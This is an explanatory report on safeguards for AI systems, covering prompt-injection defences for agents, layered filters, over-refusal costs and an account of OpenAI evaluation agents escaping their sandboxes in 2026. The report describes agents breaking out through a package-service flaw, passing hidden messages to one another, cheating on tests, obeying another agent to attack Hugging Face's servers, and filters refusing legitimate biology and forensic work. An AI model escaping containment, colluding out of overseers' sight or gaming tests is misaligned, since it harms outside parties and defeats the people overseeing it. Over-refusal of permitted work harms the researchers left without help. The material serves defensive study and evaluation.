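Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent that put every tool result straight into the conversation. When a model first narrowed the list of tools to those the task seemed to need, 20 still succeeded, presumably because the legitimate tasks needed some of the same tools. FIDES without checks allowed 21, because its planner could open a variable and read the untrusted text. With checks, no attack succeeded against any of the agents, including the basic one.

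These counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successes but the researchers judged harmless or permitted by the policy. In some of these cases, the attacker changed the wording of a text without affecting what the agent did, which might still matter to a company that relies on the agent's summaries.

The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables is meant to let the agent finish more of its work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

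| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent refers to a difference of 8 percentage points when both are subject to the same checks. With those checks, FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unrestricted agent.

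About 24 of those points are lost before any policy applies, mainly because GPT-4o often mixed up variables or failed to use the isolated model when it should have. A better model can recover much of this loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES without checks was only 6.3 points behind the basic agent, and with checks its lead over the basic agent grew from 8 points to 16.

The rest of the loss is harder to recover. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent finds in the data, and the policy is meant to block many such tasks. For example, some ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and a program that checks only where text came from can't distinguish this from a prompt injection. Even a perfect model would therefore be guaranteed to complete only about 56% of the banking tasks under these rules. The invoice agent avoids this limit only because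 somebody designed its payment tool so that untrusted invoices could do little harm.

The perfect security score also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a real company has to choose its labels without knowing which attacks it will face.

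### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their design can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of a company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of a particular series of tool calls. Then:

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

The symbol ≈ means that an outsider can't tell the two apart. If the calls would copy the bank balance into an email to a supplier, the outcome would differ between *d*₁ and *d*₂, so the design has to block those calls.

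The property holds for a fixed series of calls, but the agent may choose its calls after seeing a secret. If it emails a supplier only when the balance is above $50,000, the supplier learns something about the balance even though no email mentions it. The timing of calls can also reveal information. Preventing these leaks would require blocking almost every outgoing call once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

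The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The labels have to be right, and *Position* notes that fully trusted labels are often hard to get. For example, Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its addresses, although somebody may have shared it more widely. The policy has to cover every harmful call, the agent must be able to act only through the checked tools, and the checking program must have no exploitable bugs.

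The main advantage of the approach is that the proof doesn't require the model to resist manipulation. But the design treats the user and the model as trusted. The trust rule would allow a malicious user's request, or a harmful call that a misaligned planner makes after reading only trusted text, because both carry a trusted label. The secrecy rule would still apply, because the list of permitted readers doesn't depend on who proposed the call.

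The labels also don't show whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user told the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which was in a hidden variable. The policy allowed this because the agent had based the decision on trusted data, even though it had ignored the information most likely to explain the payment.

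### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, though no outsider had manipulated them. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work because they would have hidden what the models could do, so it relied heavily on the sandboxes.

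The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service with internet access that OpenAI ran on its own network. On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The ban on direct connections had worked, but the agent could still reach the package service and, through it, everything the service could reach.

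OpenAI had also given many sandboxes the same Artifactory credential, which let agents add files as well as download them. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in these files, although their tasks didn't call for any communication. They didn't have to exploit a flaw, and a separate read-only credential for each sandbox would probably have prevented it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, but within days agents had found another way to exchange messages through the same service.

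Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, mostly to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

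Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products allow. A limit on working time, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among ordinary permissions, might have reduced the damage.

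Information-flow control would probably have helped less in the Hugging Face incident than in an office, though it fits part of what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to on a message board. A program that labelled the message untrusted could have blocked the next consequential call. But these agents wrote their own commands, so there was no separate server-attacking tool for a policy to withhold. Some had also tried to get around their restrictions before the message board existed.

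### Warnings that did not stop the agents

People noticed warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

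OpenAI believes that safeguards it already used elsewhere would have made a large difference. It found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring in hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which the responders in June did not do.

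OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the ChatGPT product's system prompt and supporting software. Part of this reduction comes from telling the model to behave well, which shows that the agents' dispositions were easy to influence. The result doesn't show that the sandbox would have held against an agent that ignored the instructions.

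### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and redesigned its network controls so that compromising one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. It also aims to prevent a sandbox or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. People often open gaps by accident when they change a system, so OpenAI has its models continuously attack these boundaries in tests.

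It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in training or evaluation. For models in the more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity when an alert is in the most severe category, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

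Researchers differ on how far better engineering can solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues saw the attack mainly as a failure of security engineering, and the shared credential and the well-connected package service support that view. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views can be right. OpenAI could have closed every route its agents used in July, but some of those routes depended on flaws that the agents discovered and nobody at OpenAI knew about. More capable agents will presumably find more such flaws.

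## How much protection several layers give together

The benefit of defense in depth depends on how often each layer fails and on whether the layers fail on the same attempts.

### Three layers that each miss a tenth

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts, and an attempt does damage only if all three miss it. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) If the layers fail independently, the second misses a tenth of what the first let through, and the third misses a tenth of the remainder:

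Joint miss rate = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three layers instead miss exactly the same attempts, the second and third catch nothing new. The joint miss rate is then 10%, the same as for one layer.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to assume that a fraction β of each layer's misses has a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and that the other misses are independent. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. For *k* layers that each miss a share *m* of attempts:

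Joint miss rate ≈ β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)^*k*

If one tenth of each layer's misses are shared, the joint miss rate for the three layers is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%.

| Overlap between the layers' misses | Joint miss rate | Attempts that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 0.1% | 10 |
| One tenth shared | 1.07% | 107 |
| Completely shared | 10% | 1,000 |

So a fairly small common cause makes the joint miss rate more than ten times what the product of the layers' miss rates suggests. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the joint rate only to 1.01%, and adding more such layers could never bring it below 1%. Halving every layer's independent misses would also lower it only to about 1.01%, but halving the common cause would lower it to 0.57%. A developer in this position should look for the common cause before adding another filter.

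### How far real layers overlap

For two layers, a correlation can describe the overlap without any assumption about its cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity:

Joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

When the layers fail independently, the correlation ρ is zero and the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates. If ρ is positive, the second layer still helps as long as it catches something the first misses, but less than it would if the failures were independent.

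In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between checks on AI agents' actions. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were four language models acting as judges, three of them from one company.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
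|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The rules missed only about 12% of the actions that the judge missed, roughly their usual rate.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

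*N* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges in the table, *N* is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent layer would have added. Under a stricter count, which treats an action passed to a human as missed, *N* was between 1.2 and 1.4 for every pair of judges. For the rules combined with any one judge, *N* was between 1.9 and 2.1.

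The result for the rules is less reliable than it looks. It rests on seven joint misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The developers had also tuned the rules on two of the three collections of test actions. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, and their failures overlapped more with the judges'. The study also did not include anyone trying to get past the rules.

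### Why failures coincide

Language models learn from much the same public text, so two of them may share a blind spot even if different companies built them. In Yang's study, all six pairs of judges overlapped significantly, including the pairs from different companies. The risk is greater when one developer trains an input filter and an output filter on examples written by the same model, because any kind of request that the model didn't generate is missing from both filters' training data.

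If a developer's written rules about harm omit a dangerous chemical, every classifier trained from those rules may let it through. A developer that uses the same rules to filter training data, requests and answers could repeat the omission in all three. Similarly, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that if neither the input filter nor the output filter can process a language, multiplying their English miss rates gives the wrong combined miss rate for people who write in that language.

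Layers can also depend on the same infrastructure. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, shared a package service, so one flaw in it could undermine many of them. Likewise, a faulty update or a wrong setting in the program that calls the filters could switch off several at once, however different they are.

Some overlap arises because some attempts are harder to catch than others. For example, a command that looks like routine maintenance is hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates that differences in difficulty explain between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure of difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against a model with no added safeguards, and the two runs succeeded on many of the same harmful requests (a correlation of 0.62). When they tested seven safeguards, no pair had a correlation measurably above that level. Their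 data therefore don't show that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond some requests being easier to get answered.

An adaptive attacker weakens the combined protection further by looking for the rare attempt that gets past every layer and then repeating it. Each layer's miss rate also depends on the attacker's method. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one guard model cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of another kind. The tests used small open-weight models from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

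### Which mechanisms share least

The table compares the four capability control mechanisms in pairs. The ratings are rough guesses based on how the mechanisms work, since nobody has measured all six pairs in one system.

| Pair | What could defeat both | Likely overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter and output filter | The same definition of harm, training examples or underlying model | High |
| Input filter and knowledge removal | The same list of dangerous subjects | Moderate |
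| Output filter and knowledge removal | The same list of dangerous subjects | Moderate |
| Input filter and tool restrictions | A fault in the program that runs both | Low |
| Output filter and tool restrictions | A fault in the program that runs both | Low if fixed rules decide; higher if a model reviews the calls |
| Knowledge removal and tool restrictions | A permitted search tool that supplies the missing knowledge | Low |

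Tool restrictions share the fewest weaknesses with the other layers because a fixed rule doesn't have to interpret anything. Yang's results support this, although the rules in that study looked for patterns in text, which made them easier to evade than a spending cap enforced by a bank.

But low overlap between two layers' failures helps only if both layers act on the same harm. A spending cap and a virology filter probably fail quite independently, yet the cap misses every dangerous answer, so adding it to a filter that misses 10% of them still lets 10% through. For blocking dangerous written instructions, the most promising pair is probably an output filter and knowledge removal, ideally with separately written definitions of the subject. For payments, fixed limits on the payment tool, backed up by a classifier or a person, make more sense.

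Two safeguards inside the same model can also fail together, as data filtering and circuit breaking did under the combined attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

A single attack may defeat both an activation probe and the guarded model's refusal, because the probe reads the model's own representation of the text. An attack that changes this representation so that the model no longer treats a request as harmful also changes the probe's input. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes scored 0.93 at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts under ordinary conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attacker who knew about it.

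This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a probe and an external classifier make fairly different mistakes. A probe may work well alongside a separate classifier but still be a poor backup for the model's own refusal. Unlearning could also disable a probe by changing the activations it relies on.

### Counting alignment techniques as layers

Developers also combine alignment techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far this hope is justified, starting from the same contrast between independent and perfectly correlated failures.

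They chose seven techniques and seven general failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, often in reduced performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
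- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

Dung and Mai then judged which conditions would undermine each technique, based on arguments and published results. They ran no experiments. The table shows a count of their judgments.

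| Technique | How it works | Failure modes (of 7) | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| RLAIF | An AI rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| AI debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change the model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
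| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the results | 2 | 0 |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest techniques, but they share almost all their failure modes. All three add training to an already capable model and rely on its work being easier to evaluate than to do. A company that uses all three therefore gets much less protection than three independent layers would give. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but both are expensive, and a company in a competitive market may not want to pay for them.

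Debate and representation engineering have nearly opposite weaknesses. A model that only pretends to be aligned could fool representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Debate depends on a human judge and is vulnerable to collusion, while representation engineering has neither problem. Dung and Mai suggest combining them, though it is an open question whether debate works in practice. The combination would still be vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, which threatens every one of the seven techniques except Scientist AI.

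Dung and Mai acknowledge that these verdicts are tentative. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The count also gives every failure mode equal weight, though a technique with one very likely failure mode could be worse than one with five unlikely ones. Even so, the exercise takes little effort, and a developer could do the same for filters and tool restrictions before building them. Dung and Mai left monitoring and similar controls out of the comparison, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques compared.

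### The password game

More direct evidence that different defences can complement one another comes from an online game. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, gave a chatbot a secret password and invited the public to extract it. In just over five weeks in late 2024, players submitted about 280,000 prompts. Three levels of the game each added a different defence:

- a check for certain strings, such as "password", in the request or the answer;
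- a separate call to the same language model, asking it to judge the exchange;
- a longer system prompt telling the chatbot what not to reveal.

(The system prompt relies on the chatbot's obedience, so it belongs with alignment, and the other two are filters.)

The researchers took the last prompt from each session on these levels, discarded those that a weak system prompt already stopped, and ran the rest against all three defences. Only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all three, but blocking any prompt that triggered at least one stopped 87%.

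The 14.5% figure is weak evidence by itself, because three poor defences would also rarely agree. The 87% figure is more informative, but each player was trying to beat only one defence. A prompt tailored to the string check may well fail against the other two, so the defences look more complementary than they would against someone trying to beat all three.

The game's last level comes closer to that situation because it combined the three defences. Players reached it only after beating each defence separately, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of those who played it succeeded, depending on the chatbot's task. Combining the defences clearly made the game much harder. However, some players may have given up, and the players were members of the public playing for fun.

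The model-based check was unexpectedly weak. When GPT-3.5 was used as a general chatbot, 85% of players got past the check, compared with 18% who got past the longer system prompt. Pfister and colleagues suspect this is partly because the checker and the chatbot were the same model and were vulnerable to the same attacks. They caution that they had put more work into the system prompt, so the gap doesn't show that prompts are generally better than checkers.

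In the same tests, a rule that ends a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the successful attacks that none of the defences caught, because the players behind them had usually had several earlier prompts blocked. Unlike the other defences, this rule uses the session's history.

Blocking every prompt that any one defence flags also blocks harmless prompts. The researchers wrote 60 harmless prompts to resemble attacks, and only 62% got through. If the system had blocked only prompts that all three defences flagged, 99% of the harmless ones would have got through, but it would have stopped only 15% of attacks. The best rule often lies between these two, depending on how much a developer values stopping attacks and letting harmless prompts through.

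### Testing a stack

Developers can test each layer alone, the whole stack, and the stack with one layer removed, and each kind of test can reveal something different. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing components individually helps to locate a weakness, while testing them together can reveal problems in how they interact, even when each works correctly.

When testing layers separately, the developer should run every attack through every layer, even if an earlier layer would have blocked it. Otherwise the developer won't know whether later layers would also have caught the attacks that earlier layers blocked.

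The whole stack needs its own test because the layers affect one another. For example, one safeguard may rewrite a request before the next one receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to predict how a complete stack would perform from tests of its parts. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, they underestimated how often attacks succeeded. They also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

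Removing one layer at a time shows how much each contributes. In another invented example, layers A, B and C each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks when tested alone, and A and B are near duplicates:

| Layers in use | Attacks missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 9 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A and C | 10 |
| A and B | 90 |

Removing C lets through 81 more attacks, while removing either A or B lets through only one more, even though all three layers perform equally well in separate tests. The developer could reasonably drop either A or B to save money, but dropping both would be a mistake because C alone would miss 100 attacks.

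Yang found that adding rules about cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count when that layer was tested alone. But in a stack with three model judges, the extra rules added no protection, because the judges already stopped every additional action those rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that the judges had missed.

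The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often referred dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reversed when these referrals were counted as successes instead of misses. The right choice depends on whether a human would be there to review the action.

Developers need many tests to show that a stack of layers has a very low joint miss rate. If the stack misses none of *n* independent test attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it misses less than 0.1% of attacks therefore takes about 3,000 test attacks without a miss. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would require far fewer tests, but it assumes that the layers miss attacks independently, which the developer needs to check.

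The choice of attacks matters even more than their number. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered system that stopped every ordinary attack they tried on a set of catastrophic-risk questions but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for the whole system. They recommend testing stacks against attackers who understand how the layers fit together. The same applies to tests with a layer removed, since an attacker would adapt to the smaller stack. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have.

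McKenzie and colleagues also recommend that a provider avoid revealing whether the input filter, the model or the output filter blocked a request, by making every refusal look the same and take the same time. The provider can still tell users that it has blocked a request, and they would have good reason to object if it hid this. Their other recommendation is to keep the models used as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, so that attackers can't practise on a copy. That counts against using an unmodified open-weight model as a filter, even though such a model made the best filter in their own tests.

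## Why capability limits make a system less useful

Every layer of capability control blocks some harmless work, and adding layers usually blocks more. These losses have four causes, which need different remedies.

| Cost | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on harmless requests | A patient asks what a blood test means, and a biology filter stops the answer | A more accurate classifier |
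| Lost work that needs the same knowledge as harm | A vaccine developer asks how to grow a virus | Better evidence about who is asking, or a decision to accept more risk |
| Delay and computing | A user waits while a classifier checks the answer | More efficient checks, such as activation probes |
| Tasks an agent can't finish | An agent lacks a tool, or nobody approves its next step | Tools designed for the job, or faster approval |

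Added delay and computation look like the smallest of these drawbacks for text filters, because Anthropic puts the extra computation for its newest weapons filter at about 1%. But reducing delay can also make a filter less safe. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that a classifier small enough to add little delay may be much less capable than the model it checks, and a capable model can exploit that gap.

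Unfinished tasks can cost far more. In the FIDES tests, an agent with security checks completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unrestricted one. Filters add to this cost when they interrupt an agent partway through a job. Suppose a filter wrongly stops one harmless step in 1,000, and a job takes 200 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is:

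1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

An error rate that a chatbot user would hardly notice could therefore disrupt nearly one long job in five.

### What a better classifier can't fix

The first two drawbacks are easy to confuse because the person asking sees a refusal in both cases. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how a virus evades antibodies, and one of them wants to build a weapon. No classifier can tell these people apart by the question alone (see the section on input filtering), so the provider has to answer all of them or none.

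The right choice depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious request, and *B* the loss from blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

With *p* at one in 1,000, the provider should block the question if *H* is more than 999 times *B*. A question that could contribute to a pandemic easily meets that condition, even though 99.9% of the people blocked are innocent.

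A more accurate classifier helps when the text contains a clue that the old one missed. For example, it could learn that a question about a patient's antibody test has little to do with weapons. It can also use earlier messages to estimate *p*, but Wybitul objects that the user writes these messages, so an attacker can invent the context.

Some legitimate research also requires the dangerous step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that sharply lower blood pressure. A filter that blocked every request to isolate such a toxin would have blocked that research.

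Published error rates usually leave out this loss of usefulness. Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but within a safety margin, and clearly harmless. It intends to block the dual-use group, so it counts blocking a vaccine researcher's dual-use request as a correct detection. A company can therefore report a falling false-positive rate while its scientific customers lose as much work as before.

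### Measuring over-refusal

A developer can measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counting how many it declines. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports very low rates in four areas:

| Subject of the harmless requests | Fable 5 through the API | Fable 5 on Claude.ai | Opus 4.8 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
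| Child safety | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.44% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Disordered eating | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Elections | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.33% |

(The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. These tests used it without a system prompt.)

The standing instructions on Claude.ai seem to raise refusals slightly, but in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, they also raised Fable 5's share of appropriate responses from 58% to 96%. A refusal rate of 0.45% seems a small drawback next to that improvement. However, the instructions work through the model's dispositions, so they are a form of alignment rather than capability control.

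None of these four tests covers biology or cybersecurity, the subjects on which Fable's new filters cause most complaints. The tests show that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests on the tested subjects, but they provide little evidence about a separate classifier that acts on other subjects.

Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Fable 5 had a higher refusal rate than other recent models on a test of political even-handedness, mostly when someone asked for a one-sided essay or a personal opinion. In most of those cases it partly complied, for instance by writing an outline followed by counterarguments, or gave a balanced overview. These responses would reasonably count as refusals to someone who wanted the full essay, but perhaps not to someone who wanted to understand the subject.

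The choice of test requests matters even more. Anthropic's weapons filter refused 0.05% of real traffic in the 2026 study, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's complete stack refused 83% of harmless requests in their test. Both the systems and the requests were very different. Most real traffic is unrelated to dangerous topics, so the same filter will have a much higher refusal rate in a test that concentrates on borderline questions. Neither kind of test measures how often a working virologist would be refused.

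### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 made the second drawback unusually visible. The two were the public and restricted versions of one model. Fable's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Mythos had fewer filters, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

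When a filter flagged a request to Fable, Anthropic's apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and told the user about the switch. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. In the formula, a fallback lowers *B* because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. A broad filter therefore reduces the system's usefulness less than it would if it refused flagged requests.

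Software developers did not get a fallback automatically. Unless they had set one up, a flagged request through the main API failed with a stated reason, and an agent built on Fable could stop partway through a job.

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions triggered no filter, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. But the filters may affect some users much more than others. In a hypothetical example, if biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and every one of those triggered a filter, while only 1% of other sessions did, the overall rate would be about 4%. Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate under 5% even though biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

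Anthropic made the biology filter broad on purpose. Its earlier filters had covered a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but the company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because Mythos could do more of the scientific work. In one test, Mythos predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapy researchers need this ability, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too.

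Fable therefore launched with almost all biology requests going to Opus. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

Anthropic's protein designers said that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, which suggests how much scientists were missing. The loss was smaller than a factor of ten, because the company had an interest in reporting a large number and a scientist who used Opus would still have had some help. But scientists still lost legitimate work, and correcting errors could not restore it.

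In cybersecurity, the filters removed almost all of the new model's advantage. According to the system card, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says this is because the filters detected the tasks and Opus did them instead. When Anthropic turned this fallback off and blocked flagged requests, Fable made no progress on the tests.

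This result is evidence that the filters worked on people who did not try to evade them. It also measures the second drawback, since a legitimate security tester using Fable got roughly the abilities of the older model.

How much the filters reduced Fable's usefulness also depends on the alternative. Fable was much less useful to biologists and security staff than it would have been without filters. But Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it improved the filters. Compared with that delay, releasing Fable with a broad filter gave everybody else a better model sooner and left biologists roughly as well off as before. This defence is reasonable for a short period, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays broad.

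### What changed after launch

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People could ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Flagged requests now went to Opus 5, a newer model.

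After the update, the filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The new classifier had greatly reduced the first drawback, but Anthropic had deliberately left most of the second in place.

It is unclear which fallbacks the 85% figure covers. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from 1 September, says the filters fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August wording is right, most of the original fallbacks were unnecessary even by Anthropic's standards. If the September wording is right, the figure leaves out professional research, and the total number of biology fallbacks could have fallen by much less.

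Fable 5.1 also reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic describes this as a reduction in false positives, but says that part of it came from a new decision to let people look for software vulnerabilities. It otherwise aimed to block much the same dual-use exchanges as before. By allowing these searches, Anthropic made the system more useful but accepted whatever risk came with them. The published figure doesn't separate the effect of this rule change from gains in accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how much better the classifier became.

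Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems), writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model. The later Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about a further 60% in early testing. If the two reductions measured the same thing, about 16% of the original interventions would remain (0.4 × 0.4), but one counts interventions per Claude Code session and the other may not.

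A comparison in the September announcement comes closer to measuring the total loss on programming work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic ran Fable with its normal filters on and had Opus 4.8 complete any flagged cybersecurity tasks. The filters therefore seem to have lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, or 8% of the Mythos score, although some of the gap may be chance variation between runs. The test doesn't show whether the filter flagged tasks by mistake or because they were dual-use work it was meant to catch.

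### The complaint from security teams

Security staff have a strong complaint because they often need to handle the same material as attackers, and may need to do so quickly. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, takes its title from the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. An analyst may need a model to unscramble malicious code or explain how an exploit works. If it refuses, the analyst has to do the job by hand while the attack continues.

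Bianco's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. When the company tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, he writes, the model refused the forensic request. Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer limits. It could switch because hosting such models is its business, but a hospital or a small bank probably couldn't.

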